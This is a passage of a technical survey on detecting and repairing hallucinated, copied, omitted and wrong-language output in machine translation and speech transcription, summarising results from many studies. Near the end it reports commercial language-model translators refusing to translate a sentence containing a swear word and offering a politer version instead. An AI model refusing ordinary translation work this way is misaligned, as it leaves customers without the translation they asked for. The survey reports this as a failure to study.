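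Nobody has tested this explanation directly by collecting a large set of natural copies, having people judge which ones were wrong, and comparing the model's confidence in them with its confidence in its other translations. The nearest evidence is from Malinin and Gales's forced copies of normal English sentences, on which confidence did about as well as guessing, whereas on foreign input it did far worse.

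Natural copies could be easier or harder to detect from the model's confidence than forced ones. A copy that wins the search already has a high probability under the model, so confidence should be higher than in a forced copy, which would make it harder to detect. But the good translations in that test were written by humans, and a copy would stand out more next to the model's own translations.

Even if confidence detected copies no better than chance, the overall score could still look respectable. Adding 50 such copies to the 294 German–English hallucinations would lower the ROC-AUC from 83.4% to about 78.5%. A developer would need a separate score for copies to notice the problem.

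A second gap is in new domains, where Wang and Sennrich's measurements on a medical model suggest that confidence should work poorly. The result on HalOmi suggests the opposite, but that dataset mixes encyclopedia sentences with comments, and its translations come from a model trained on text from across the web. Neither study measured how well confidence separates real hallucinations from good translations when a narrowly trained model translates a new kind of text.

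## Trials of checks and repairs that do not rely on confidence alone

Confidence is a poor guide to copies and omissions, and it can also miss hallucinations on unfamiliar text. Xu and colleagues trained a German–English and an English–Chinese model on data from news translation competitions, then had bilingual annotators judge about 400 translations from each. The German sentences came from European Union legislation and the English ones from TED talks. The models' own probability scored 37.7% at detecting detached hallucinations on the legislation, which is worse than guessing, and 49.8% on the talks. It was sometimes low for a faithful translation with rare words and high for a hallucination with common ones. Sentence length may explain part of the result if these were total probabilities rather than averages per token.

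Other checks use the text itself, a second model, or the inner workings of the translator.

### Word overlap with the source

The simplest check applies Ott and colleagues' 50% overlap rule to the source and the output, which requires no model and almost no computation. It flags every exact copy but almost no omissions or fluent hallucinations, because their words are in the target language.

A few correct translations also exceed the overlap threshold, including nine of the 3,003 human translations in the English–German test by Liu and colleagues. Some overlap is normal, since 1,774 of the 3,003 share at least one word with the source. About two thirds of the shared words are names, 13% are prepositions such as "in", and 9% are numbers.

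The rule flagged 20 outputs from the model trained from scratch and 50 from the pre-trained one. For 5 of the 20 and 18 of the 50, the human translation shared no words with the source, so the copying was almost certainly wrong. If both models also copied the nine sentences that the human translators left mostly unchanged, 11 of the 20 flagged outputs and 41 of the 50 were real errors, so the rule is more precise on a model that copies a lot.

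Leaving names and numbers out of the count would reduce the false alarms. Numbers are easy to recognise, but capital letters are a poor guide to names in German, which capitalises every noun. The rule also misses output that paraphrases the source in the source language.

### The language of the output

A language classifier flags any output that isn't in the language the user asked for, so it can catch paraphrases in the source language, full copies and translations into a third language. It misses omissions and fluent hallucinations because they are in the right language, and it may still classify a half-German sentence as English.

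A good quality score doesn't make this check unnecessary. Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, took one online system's translations of the same English sentences into three languages and scored them with COMET as if the user had asked for a different language. COMET scores here run from 0 to 1:

| Output | Russian wanted | Ukrainian wanted | Chinese wanted |
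|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into the right language | 0.853 | 0.832 | 0.862 |
| Translation into Russian | – | 0.807 | 0.655 |
| Translation into Ukrainian | 0.797 | – | 0.644 |
| Translation into Chinese | 0.536 | 0.540 | – |
| Fluent but unrelated text in the right language | 0.463 | 0.472 | 0.435 |
| Empty output | 0.316 | 0.329 | 0.391 |

When the user wanted Ukrainian, a Russian translation scored almost as well on COMET as a Ukrainian one. Even Chinese text scored higher than an unrelated sentence in Ukrainian. If a system answered 5% of Ukrainian requests in Russian, its average score would fall by only about 0.001. Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues also warn in *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) that COMET does not penalise output in the wrong language. Zouhar and colleagues recommend running language identification first and scoring any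 output in an unexpected language as zero.

They don't report how many good translations a classifier would reject. The filter that Herold and colleagues tested on training data discarded about 6% of clean German–English pairs, but it rejected a pair if either side failed. Even half that rate would mean 30,000 false alarms in a million translations, which is too many for people to read but few enough to translate again automatically. Flagging only the outputs that the classifier assigns to the source language would probably avoid many of these false alarms, because the classifier labels lines full of numbers more or less at random.

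### Similarity in meaning

A check for hallucinations has to compare the meaning of the source sentence with that of its translation. LASER and LaBSE can do this with their sentence vectors. In 2022, Dale and colleagues tested both on the German–English outputs that professional translators had judged for Guerreiro and colleagues.

They also tried a model trained on XNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in 15 languages with labels for whether one sentence follows from the other. The score multiplies the probabilities for the two directions:

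score = P(output follows from source) × P(source follows from output)

For a good translation, both probabilities might be 0.95, which gives a score of about 0.90. If the output about the train to Bern leaves out the tree on the tracks, it still follows from the source, but the source no longer follows from it, so the score might be 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05. This check can therefore catch omissions too. Dale and colleagues found that the 20% of outputs with the lowest XNLI scores included a large proportion of all the shortened translations, more than the lowest-scoring 20% with LaBSE.

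The last column below shows how many alarms are correct when the threshold is loose enough to catch 90% of fully detached hallucinations.

| Check | All hallucinations, ROC-AUC | Fully detached, ROC-AUC | Fully detached, correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 83.0 | 93.5 | 31% |
| Source's share of influence (ALTI+) | 84.9 | 98.7 | 67% |
| LASER | 79.4 | 91.2 | 21% |
| LaBSE | 91.7 | 98.5 | 70% |
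| XNLI | 90.9 | 98.7 | 60% |
| COMET-QE | 70.2 | 66.1 | 6% |

LaBSE did much better than LASER, probably because its training included ranking good translations above bad ones. LaBSE also outperformed the model's own confidence, but it may not do so in other languages, since the two methods did about equally well on the 18 translation directions in HalOmi.

### How much the output draws on the source

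ALTI+ needs only the translator. At each layer of the network, it treats the result as a sum of contributions from the input tokens and traces these contributions through to the output. This gives each output token a share of influence from the source and a share from the tokens already written. The check averages the source's share over the whole output and flags translations where it is low. Averaging probably explains why the method is very good at detecting fully detached output but not hallucinations in general, since a few invented words in a long sentence barely change the average.

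Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2021) introduced the idea that low source influence marks a hallucination. Xu and colleagues instead based their detector on a pattern they had seen in provoked hallucinations, where the influence stays on the same few source words.

The detector divides the output into short windows, averages each source token's influence within a window, and computes the cosine similarity between neighbouring windows. For example, if the influences of three source words are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 in one window and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 in the next, the similarity is 0.26, as expected when a translation moves through the sentence. If the influences don't change, the similarity is 1.

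A classifier with fewer than 400 parameters combines these similarities with the influence of the first and last source tokens. Xu and colleagues trained it on about 1,000 translations, roughly half of them provoked hallucinations, and tested it on the legislation and the talks:

| Check | German–English legislation, ROC-AUC | English–Chinese talks, ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Translator's probability | 37.7 | 49.8 |
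| LASER | 89.5 | 75.3 |
| COMET-QE | 82.4 | 89.4 |
| Large language network (XLM-R) trained on artificial errors | 45.6 | 93.3 |
| Influence patterns, measured by attention | 70.1 | 68.6 |
| Influence patterns, measured by dividing up the credit | 91.4 | 96.5 |

The XLM-R detector did very well on the talks but worse than guessing on the legislation, so testing it on only one could have badly misled a developer. The small classifier did well on both, but its scores fell to 76.6% and 80.0% without the window similarities. It also caught a few omissions by accident, which counted as false alarms.

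In *Using Source-Side Confidence Estimation for Reliable Translation into Unfamiliar Languages*, Sible and Chiang (2025) use a related method to help people who can't read the translation. They measure how much a slight change to each source word's vector would change the probability of the output, then highlight the words with the largest effect so that the user can rephrase them. The method scored 0.19 out of a possible 1 at finding mistranslated words, compared with 0.12 for a method that traces improbable output tokens back to the source. The test covered only single-word errors, labelled by GPT-4o, so it provides little evidence about copies or hallucinations.

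### Trained quality estimators

Quality estimators learn from human ratings of translations. In *ACES*, Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou (2022) tested COMET-QE, CometKiwi and others on failures that include omissions and untranslated text. Their 36,476 examples cover 146 language pairs. Each example contains a good translation and a worse one, and a metric succeeds if it scores the good one higher. They report results on a scale from −1 to 1, which the table converts into success rates. The table also includes chrF as an example of a metric that uses a reference translation.

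| Metric | Omissions | Untranslated text | Wrong but related language |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET-QE | 70% | 57% | 25% |
| CometKiwi | 92% | 62% | 32% |
| UniTE-src | 97% | 27% | 29% |
| KG-BERTScore | 91% | 27% | 65% |
| chrF, with a reference | 89% | 89% | 85% |

The newer estimators nearly always detected missing content. Detection is harder in real use because there is no complete translation of the same sentence to compare with, and a single threshold has to work for every sentence.

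A score threshold can fail to catch empty output. In Zouhar and colleagues' German–English test, CometKiwi gave empty output an average score of 0.537, compared with 0.447 for fluent but unrelated sentences. Eight of 550 real translations scored lower than an empty line would have. A rule that rejects empty output avoids the problem.

The low scores in the last column are partly due to the test's design. It compared a human translation into the wrong language, for example Catalan when the user wanted Spanish, with a machine translation into the right one. An estimator that isn't given the requested language may reasonably score the human translation higher.

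### Why a copy can look faithful

A copy has the same meaning as the source, and nearly every word in it comes from the source, so checks for output unrelated to the source may accept it.

Two studies have tested this for quality estimators. The untranslated examples in *ACES* include both single words and whole sentences. On whole sentences, some estimators almost always preferred the copy to a real translation, but CometKiwi and MS-COMET-QE-22 did well, perhaps because they had learned to tell languages apart. Single untranslated words must therefore have lowered CometKiwi's score to 62%.

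*On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022) reports that COMET-QE gave copies of the source an average score of 0.126 and good translations 0.114. COMET, which also used a reference translation, gave copies −0.079 and good translations 0.531. The paper notes that people could use copies to manipulate scores in a competition and suggests a language check as a defence.

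LASER and LaBSE favour copies by design, as the filtering experiments showed for LASER. XNLI should have the same weakness, since every sentence follows from itself. Neither Dale and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues report testing their detectors on copies.

The claim that measures of source influence accept copies is also an inference. In a copy, the source should have a large share of the influence on almost every token. The most influential source word should also move forward one step at a time, so neighbouring windows would differ as they do in a good translation. The one piece of supporting evidence comes from the multilingual study by Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues, whose main detector measured the source's contribution. Copies were among the failures that the study's detectors missed.

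### Combining checks

The checks differ in which failures they can find:

| Check | Full copies | Omissions | Detached hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | Yes | No | No |
| Language identification | Yes | No | No |
| LaBSE | No | Some | Yes |
| XNLI | Probably not (untested) | Many | Yes |
| Source influence | Probably not (untested) | Few | Yes |
| COMET-QE | No | Some | Poorly |
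| CometKiwi | Yes | Yes, in paired tests | Fairly well |

CometKiwi comes closest to covering everything, but on the German–English data it was worse than plain confidence at finding fully detached hallucinations.

Requiring two checks to agree makes alarms more reliable but misses more errors. On the legislation, Xu and colleagues' classifier caught 76% of the hallucinations, and 87% of its alarms were correct. When LASER also had to flag a translation, every alarm was correct, but the two together caught only 46% of the hallucinations.

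Agreement between detectors is more useful when errors are rare. Xu and colleagues translated 10,000 English news sentences into Chinese and read the 20 most suspicious outputs from each detector. Hallucinations made up 45% of the outputs picked by their own classifier, 45% of those picked by XLM-R and 35% of those picked by LASER. They then set each detector to flag 1% of the outputs and kept only those that two detectors had flagged. Their classifier and LASER agreed on nine outputs, eight of which were hallucinations. Their classifier and XLM-R agreed on twelve, of which ten were hallucinations.

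Requiring agreement can't work for a word-overlap check and a hallucination detector, because they detect different failures and should rarely flag the same translation. An alarm from either one has to count, so the false alarms from both add up.

### An example with a million sentences

Suppose a system translates a million English news sentences into German and copies 5,000 of them. Reviewers have time to read 10,000 outputs, or 1%. If they choose at random, they can expect to find 50 copies.

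If they read the least confident 1% instead, the result depends on how the model scores copies. The closest measurements come from Malinin and Gales, who forced their models to score copies and compared the scores with those of human translations. The estimates below assume that confidence follows a bell curve of the same width for copies and translations.

| Case from Malinin and Gales | ROC-AUC of confidence | Copies among the 10,000 least confident |
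|---|---|---|
| English–German models, copied English | 58.3 | about 106 |
| Random choice | 50 | 50 |
| English–French models, copied English | 40.5 | about 19 |
| English–German models, copied German | 11.3 | about 0 |

Even in the best case, reviewers would miss 98% of the copies. The bell curve is only an approximation, and very short copies would probably show up more often.

The overlap rule would flag all 5,000 copies if they are exact. It would also flag about 3,000 correct translations full of names and numbers, such as sports results or lists of countries, if these occur at the rate Liu and colleagues found in human translations. Of the roughly 8,000 flagged outputs, 63% would be copying errors. That leaves time to check the 2,000 least confident outputs for hallucinations.

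The 3,000 is a rough estimate from nine sentences, and sampling error alone would allow anything from about 1,400 to 5,700. Product catalogues and software manuals could produce many more false alarms. If 3% of correct translations exceeded the threshold, there would be nearly 35,000 alarms in all, and reading 10,000 of them at random would turn up about 1,400 copies, still far more than confidence would find.

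### Translating flagged sentences again

Flagged translations can be repaired without a person. Guerreiro and colleagues took 200 translations in which their model had low confidence, translated each source ten more times with dropout switched on, and used COMET-QE to choose the best version. The share of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%, and the number of hallucinations fell by two thirds. Almost all the translations that were already correct stayed correct. Most hallucinations therefore seem to result from chance rather than a deep defect in the model, although those fully detached from the source were the hardest to repair.

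COMET-QE worked here, although it had performed poorly as a detector. It is evidently better at picking the best of ten translations than at scoring how bad a terrible one is.

Dale and colleagues tried the same repair on a harder sample of 200 sentences, more than half of which had hallucinated translations. Only 20% of the original translations were correct. Choosing the new version with ALTI+ raised that to 49%, with COMET-QE to 54% and with LaBSE to 56%. All three methods cut hallucinations by a factor of 2.5 to 3. LaBSE left the fewest (16%, compared with 22% for COMET-QE). The 85% in the earlier study therefore depends on which sentences the detector flags.

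Each flagged sentence needs ten extra translations, plus the time to score them. This adds about 4% to the translation work if the detector flags 0.4% of the text, and 10% if it flags 1%. In automatic tests, quality was still rising at ten versions, so a developer could choose to generate more.

Neither study tested this repair on copies, and it could make them more common. If one of the ten new versions is a copy, LaBSE will give it the highest possible similarity score and rank it above the other nine, even if they are good translations. COMET-QE may do the same. Removing versions that overlap heavily with the source before ranking the rest should prevent this. Ott and colleagues did something similar during the search.

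Liu and colleagues' copying penalty repairs copies more directly, by lowering the probability of source words during the search. Among sentences whose human translation copied nothing, it reduced the number of mostly copied outputs from 18 to 3. It also made the output more fluent, as measured by an outside language model's perplexity (lower for more natural text), which fell from 95.1 to 62.3.

### Contrasting the real source with a wrong one

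A hallucination such as "The staff were very friendly and helpful" is about as probable for one source sentence as for another. Sennrich, Vamvas and Mohammadshahi (2024), in *Mitigating Hallucinations and Off-target Machine Translation with Source-Contrastive and Language-Contrastive Decoding*, use this fact during the search. They score each possible next token with the real source and again with a randomly chosen one:

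score = log P(token | real source) − λ × log P(token | random source)

λ controls the strength of the contrast. In a made-up example with λ = 0.5, a hallucinated word has a probability of 0.40 with the real source and 0.35 with the random one, while the correct word has probabilities of 0.30 and 0.01, respectively. Ordinary search would rank the hallucinated word higher, but the new scores are −0.39 for that word and 1.10 for the correct one.

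Contrasting sources and languages reduced the number of very poor translations (chrF below 10) by 67% to 83% on average across 57 translation directions with two multilingual models, M2M-100 and SMaLL-100. The method needs no retraining or second model, but the model has to compute every step at least twice.

Contrasting sources alone is unlikely to suppress copies. A copied word might have a probability of 0.99 with the real source and 0.001 with a random one, which gives it a score of 3.44, well above that of the correct word in the example. The paper's second method, which keeps the source but contrasts the right target language with a wrong one, is better suited to suppressing copies. If the wrong language is the source language, copied words should be highly probable with that language too and lose their advantage.

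### Training on preferences

Translating again and contrasting sources both slow the system down. Preference training moves the cost to an earlier stage. The developer collects pairs of outputs for the same source, one good and one hallucinated, and trains the model to prefer the good one. A common form of the loss is:

loss = −log σ(β × [log P(good | source) − log P(bad | source)])

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the difference counts. With β = 0.1, a hallucination at −6 and a good translation at −12 give a loss of 1.04. If training moves the hallucination to −20 and the good translation to −9, the loss falls to 0.29. Cross-entropy training only raises the probability of the target sentence, while this loss also directly lowers the probability of a specific bad output.

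*Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (Tang, Chatterjee and Garg, 2025) reports that preference training focused on hallucinations reduced the hallucination rate by an average of 96% across five language pairs while preserving overall quality. The reduction was 89% in three target languages that were not part of the training.

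Preference training should also reduce copying if the bad outputs in the training pairs are copies. But if the good outputs are chosen with a similarity measure or quality estimator that favours copies, some of them may be copies, and training would make copying more likely.

*On the Copying Problem of Unsupervised NMT* (2023) addresses copying in models that learn to translate without sentence pairs. Its baseline models copied heavily when translating between English and Kazakh or Gujarati, even though those two languages are not normally written in the Latin alphabet. As a remedy, the paper adds to the training a language discriminator, a classifier that penalises the model when its output is in the wrong language.

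## Observations of large language models and deployed systems

A translator built on a large language model has to identify its task from the prompt, and it can return the source sentence untranslated if it misses the instruction to translate. Older systems did not have this problem because they were built only to translate. Guerreiro and colleagues report a Vietnamese output that means "This is an English sentence, so there is no way to translate it into ..." Another output restates the task in Lithuanian and then leaves the source sentence in English.

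Faulty training pairs may still contribute, because language models also learn from web text. Both causes can produce the same copied output, so counting failures can't show which cause was responsible.

### Failures collected from 16 million translations

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging Multilingual LLMs*, found that leading language models made almost no errors on older hallucination collections, including the German–English data and HalOmi. They therefore built a harder one, HalloMTBench. Four commercial models (Qwen3-Max from Alibaba, Claude-3.5-Sonnet from Anthropic, Gemini-2.0-Flash from Google and GPT-4o-mini from OpenAI) translated 4.07 million English sentences, 370,000 for each of 11 target languages. Three language models judged the 16 million outputs, and whenever at least two of them flagged one, it went to a team of five professional linguists. The linguists confirmed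 5,435 failures and sorted them into four classes:

| Class | What the output does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Untranslated | Repeats the source or paraphrases it in English | "Honestly, I liked you. Blah blah blah.", where the user wanted Chinese |
| Wrong language | Uses a language that is neither the source nor the target | Chinese text where the user wanted Japanese |
| Invented addition | Adds content with no basis in the source | "I got a Sky Q Mini Box" becomes a purchase on Tmall, a Chinese shopping site |
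| Repetition | Gets stuck in a loop | A correct translation, then the same Chinese character over and over |

Wrong-language output made up 69.2% of the failures for GPT-4o-mini and 66.8% for Gemini-2.0-Flash, while invented additions made up 68.8% for Qwen3-Max. Untranslated output therefore made up at most a third of each model's failures, and probably much less, since it shares the remainder with two other classes.

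The wrong language was usually closely related to the right one (Spanish instead of Portuguese) or shared a script with it (Chinese instead of Japanese). Portuguese had 1,025 failures and Chinese had 51, from the same number of sentences.

Wu and colleagues then gave the 5,435 source sentences to 17 models, the newest from September 2025. GPT-4o-mini, Claude-3.7-Sonnet and GPT-4o failed on 33% to 34% of the sentences. Nearly all the others failed on less than 58%, but Seed-X-PPO-7B, a small translation model from ByteDance, failed on 84%. GPT-4o and Claude-3.7-Sonnet were also two of the three judges, which may have lowered their measured failure rates.

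The benchmark contains only sentences that some model had already failed on, so these percentages are not error rates in normal use. GPT-4o's 34% comes to about 1,830 failures, or 0.04% of the original 4.07 million sentences. The same calculation gives 0.11% for Seed-X. The real rates are probably higher, because these models can also fail on sentences that the original four models translated correctly, which the benchmark leaves out. In the full data, failures were most common in texts under 50 characters, at about 0.24%, and least common in texts of 100 to 499 characters.

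The judges agreed with the linguists on at least 99.86% of the cases of repetition, untranslated output and wrong language, and on 93.68% of the additions. But the linguists saw only outputs that the judges had flagged, so the agreement rates don't measure how many failures the judges missed. The judges' prompt for untranslated output describes the source and the translation as identical. If the pipeline used that prompt only for identical texts, it probably missed many half-translated sentences.

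Training a model to reason may make wrong-language output more common. Wu and colleagues report an 87.9% failure figure on Vietnamese for DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with reinforcement learning to reason, whereas its base model, DeepSeek-V3, had trouble mainly with Arabic. The evidence is weak because it comes from very few models and from sentences selected for failure.

HalloMTBench has no class for omissions and excludes minor additions. This helps explain why its rates are much lower than those of Tencent's Hunyuan team, which found omissions or additions in roughly one in eighteen outputs from its 2026 model. Older dedicated translation models also still drop content. In *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (2026), a change to the source text made NLLB omit a whole sentence that it had translated correctly before.

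### A model that almost never wrote Turkish

Some language models fail far more often than 0.24% of the time on ordinary sentences. *Evaluating the Impact of Verbal Multiword Expressions on Machine Translation* tested eight systems on English sentences with idioms and similar expressions, such as "spill the beans". A program called lingua guessed the language of each output, and the output counted as invalid if the guess did not match the language requested. These are some of the highest rates:

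| System | Target language | Invalid outputs |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMAX | Turkish | 99.89% |
| LLaMAX | Japanese | 99.80% |
| LLaMAX | German | 16.03% |
| GemmaX2 | Japanese | 78.68% |
| GemmaX2 | Czech | 75.69% |
| GemmaX2 | Turkish | 74.91% |
| Opus-MT | Turkish | 62.74% |

LLaMAX and GemmaX2 are language models adapted for translation. The test used 3,917 sentences with such expressions, and 99.89% of LLaMAX's Turkish outputs failed, so only about four passed.

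The language check can't be the main cause, because the other five systems translated the same sentences into Turkish with no more than 10% invalid outputs. A failure this complete also looks different from the occasional copies in earlier experiments. LLaMAX can supposedly translate between more than 100 languages, so a likely explanation is that the prompt did not work for Turkish and Japanese.

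Opus-MT is a conventional translation model that takes no written instruction, so failure to follow one can't explain its invalid output. The version used here is labelled "en-trk", where "trk" is the code for the whole Turkic language family, so some of the invalid output may be in a language related to Turkish.

The invalid outputs include both copies and text in other languages, but the paper doesn't count them separately. LLaMAX returned "Warm in winter and cool in summer, Fen said." unchanged when asked for German. It also began a Czech translation with "Prior to becoming a Volunteer, I was a" before switching to Czech. GemmaX2 translated a sentence about the British Home Office into good French instead of Turkish.

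Average quality scores can hide these failures. GemmaX2 scored highest of the eight systems on one of the two quality measures, but the comparison excluded its invalid outputs.

### Internal features that start a translation

*Finding the Translation Switch* (January 2026) looked for the point inside a language model where it commits to translating. It studied Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, using a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks the model's internal state at each layer into thousands of components, called features, only a few of which are active at a time.

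The researchers first found 1,004 features that were active in at least 60% of English–Chinese translation prompts at the end of the source sentence, the name of the target language or the end of the prompt. They then measured how each feature changed the model's internal state and kept the 45 that pushed it in nearly the same direction every time.

To test whether these features matter, the researchers switched them off or doubled their strength while the model was translating. Switching off the consistent features in one layer raised the hallucination rate by 48 percentage points. Doubling a single feature lowered it, even for languages that had played no part in the search:

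| Target language | Hallucination rate, normal | Hallucination rate, feature doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 19.2% | 10.4% |
| Japanese | 30.8% | 17.9% |
| Russian | 29.5% | 16.4% |
| Arabic | 42.5% | 29.5% |

A language model counted the hallucinations, which here include repeated source text, output in an unexpected language and empty output. The rates are high partly because the tested model is very small.

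The feature seems to work by making the model write phrases such as "Translation:", after which a translation is the natural continuation. Doubling the feature increased the share of Arabic outputs with such phrases from 46.4% to 77.1%.

Ordinary training on sentence pairs also removes most of these failures. With 20,000 random English–Chinese pairs, the small model's failure rate fell from 19.2% to 3.6%. With 20,000 good pairs that barely activated the features, it fell to 0.9%. On a Llama model, however, simply choosing the best translations worked slightly better than choosing pairs this way (0.1% compared with 0.3%).

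These results suggest that the model could already translate but often failed to start. They don't rule out faulty training pairs as a cause. Older translation models that learned copying from bad data also settle into copying within the first few tokens, so steering them towards translation at that point might help too.

### Refusals, comments and small additions in commercial systems

*Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (Vasileva and Sim, 2026) describes spurious text from language models at Language Weaver, a commercial translation provider. One example is the phrase "Translation:", which is an error because the customer wants only the translation. The company noticed the problem when its quality-estimation models gave good ratings to translations that human translators had marked down.

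Some outputs contain no translation. For a sentence with a swear word, one model's output was an apology, a refusal and an offer to translate a more polite version. Refusals from other models cited threatening language or copyright. When asked to translate "1/3" into Japanese, a model produced an explanation that a fraction needs no translation, but also a Japanese version in case the user wanted one.

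The smallest additions are the hardest to find. In one Dutch translation, "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" became North Korea's program. The addition is a word or two long and sounds plausible, but it could cause political trouble if the country is wrong.

Vasileva and Sim tested two detectors. One is a quality-estimation model further trained on artificial examples of spurious text. The other aligns the words of the source and the translation, and flags the translation if two or more neighbouring words in it correspond to nothing in the source.

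| Test set | Cases of spurious text | Quality estimator: caught / correct alarms | Word matching: caught / correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst- and best-rated competition translations | 54 of 4,901 | 80% / 86% | 100% / 89% |
| Problems noticed during development | 239 of 955 | 54% / 98% | 34% / 20% |
| Problems reported by post-editors | 22 of 44 | 36% / 100% | 95% / 95% |
| Very short additions | 22 of 197 | 18% / 100% | 77% / 22% |

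Most of these sets consist of examples that staff or customers had noticed or that were selected using scores, so the counts don't show how often the problem occurs.

On very short additions, word matching caught 17 of the 22 but also raised 59 false alarms. Many came from ordinary differences between languages, such as Italian needing several words for the English "get". In at least three cases, the model had added words to make the meaning clearer, as a good human translator might. Elsewhere, Vasileva and Sim cite "Al's was around the corner", which was translated into Italian with an added explanation that Al's is a shop. A detector would need to distinguish this helpful addition from the invented reference to North Korea.

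Word matching should also miss copies, since each word of a copy matches itself. It does not test for omissions, because it checks only whether the words in the translation have a match in the source.

Vasileva and Sim did not test the translator's own confidence, which might miss refusals. Once a model has written "I apologize, but I don't feel comfortable", the rest is formulaic, so the model likely assigns a high probability to most of the remaining tokens, much as it does in a long copy.

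### Asking the model how confident it is

Users can also ask a language model to rate a translation in words or numbers. Unlike token probability, this rating does not necessarily drop when a sentence has several good translations.

*Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense, 2026) compared the two kinds of confidence using translations from English into Chinese, Czech, Hindi, Japanese and Russian by two open models from 2024, Aya23 and Llama3-70B. Human annotators had marked the errors in 534 test translations for each model and language. The researchers asked each model about its translations in a separate prompt, without mentioning that they were its own.

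The score in the table, F1, combines the share of flagged tokens that are wrong with the share of wrong tokens that the method flags:

F1 = 2 × (correct alarms × errors caught) / (correct alarms + errors caught)

If a method catches 30% of the errors and 10% of its alarms are correct, it scores 2 × (0.10 × 0.30) / 0.40 = 0.15, compared with 1 for a perfect method.

| Method | Aya23 | Llama3-70B |
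|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Token probability | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Entropy (spread of the model's prediction) | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Model lists the parts it doubts | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Model gives each word a number from 0 to 1 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Model gives each word a label, from "very uncertain" to "very certain" | 0.10 | 0.17 |

Every method beats random labels, but none is good enough to rely on. The best method depends on the model and the language. The task is difficult partly because translations between these well-resourced languages contain few wrong tokens.

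Stated confidence and token probability were almost unrelated. Their rank correlation, which would be 1 if both ranked the tokens in the same order, never exceeded 0.18 for any language with either model. If their errors are similarly unrelated, combining the two might catch more mistakes than either alone, but Marashian and colleagues did not evaluate a combination.

Stated confidence is also coarse, so only a few thresholds give different results. When asked for a number between 0 and 1, both models always gave a multiple of 0.1, and about 97% of Aya23's word ratings were multiples of 0.2.

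Stated confidence might be useful for catching copies, because the second prompt gives the model both sentences and the name of the target language, and so another chance to detect that nothing has been translated. However, the study doesn't report results for copied output. The studies of HalloMTBench, Turkish output, translation features and commercial systems don't either, and none of them compares confidence across types of failure. All of these studies leave open whether a language model is as confident in a copy as the older English–French models were.

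### Wrong answers with high certainty

The evidence on confident errors is better in question answering. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, tested whether language models give wrong answers with high certainty even to questions they can answer correctly.

The researchers first collected factual questions that a model answered correctly in all six attempts, one using its most probable answer and five using random sampling. They then put extra text before each question. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. In another, two students called Alice and Bob prepare for a test, and the prompt contains deliberate spelling mistakes. With the added text, the model got some of the questions wrong.

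The researchers set the threshold for high certainty at the value that best separated right from wrong answers in a sample with equal numbers of each. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were still above it. The result held for three measures of certainty: the probability of the answer's first token, its lead over the second most probable token, and how much the meaning varied across repeated answers.

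Correct answers generally had higher certainty, so the measures are useful. But a stricter threshold would also reject more correct answers, because many of them had low certainty.

Models trained to follow instructions were more certain of their wrong answers. About 20% of the wrong answers to the child's questions had a first-token probability of at least 0.5 in the base version of Mistral, and at least 0.9 in the instruction-following version. Larger models did not help either. Gemma-2 with 27 billion parameters was about as certain of its wrong answers as the version with 9 billion, or slightly more so.

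For Mistral on one set of questions, the confident errors from the two prompts overlapped by 28%, compared with 5% for random selections of the same number of wrong answers, so the confident errors were not random. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025) describes similar errors, false answers that a model gives with unusually high confidence, and reports that they persist even when the model is given evidence against them.

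The result resembles a missed translation instruction, because in both cases the wording of the prompt can keep a model from doing something it is able to do. But the percentages don't apply to translation. Two of the three measures use only the start of a short answer, and in the older translators a copy had low probability only at the start. A check on the first few tokens might catch copies that an average over the whole sentence misses. It would still need testing on language models, because a model that has missed the instruction might assign high probability to its output from the first token.

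### Invented text in speech transcription

Speech recognisers can also produce fluent text that has no basis in their input. The best-documented case is Whisper, an open model from OpenAI that transcribes 99 languages. For *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) used it to transcribe more than 13,000 recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder. About 1% of the transcriptions contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken.

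Of these inventions, 38% (nearly four in every thousand transcriptions) were harmful, for example because they described violence, made false claims about people or implied a false authority. In an example from Koenecke (2024), a speaker said only that a boy was going to take an umbrella. Whisper transcribed this correctly, then added a passage about a "terror knife" and the killing of a number of people.

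Whisper invented text more often for speakers with longer pauses, a symptom of aphasia. Later researchers therefore tested it on audio with no speech at all, where any text is an error. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) collected the phrases that Whisper most often invents, so that software can remove them afterwards. Whisper large-v3 wrote text for 40.3% of the inputs in that study, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026).

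Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, found even higher rates, and compared large-v3 with a Malay version of Whisper whose training had included audio without speech:

| | Whisper large-v3 | Malay version |
|---|---|---|
| Writes words on room noise (42 clips) | 61.9% | 16.7% |
| Writes words on music (600 clips) | 97.0% | 31.0% |
| Writes words on other sounds (1,168 clips) | 89.9% | 9.3% |
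| Recovers phrases that someone really spoke | 69.8% | 41.1% |

Whisper large-v3 produced output for every clip without speech, if a lone full stop counts as output. Rates from different studies are hard to compare because they depend on what counts as output and, just as much, on the choice of audio. Zolkepli searched for invented text in two collections drawn largely from YouTube and found it in 54.7% of the clips from one and 0.41% from the other. The second collection had been cut to include only speech, which removes most of the places where Whisper invents text.

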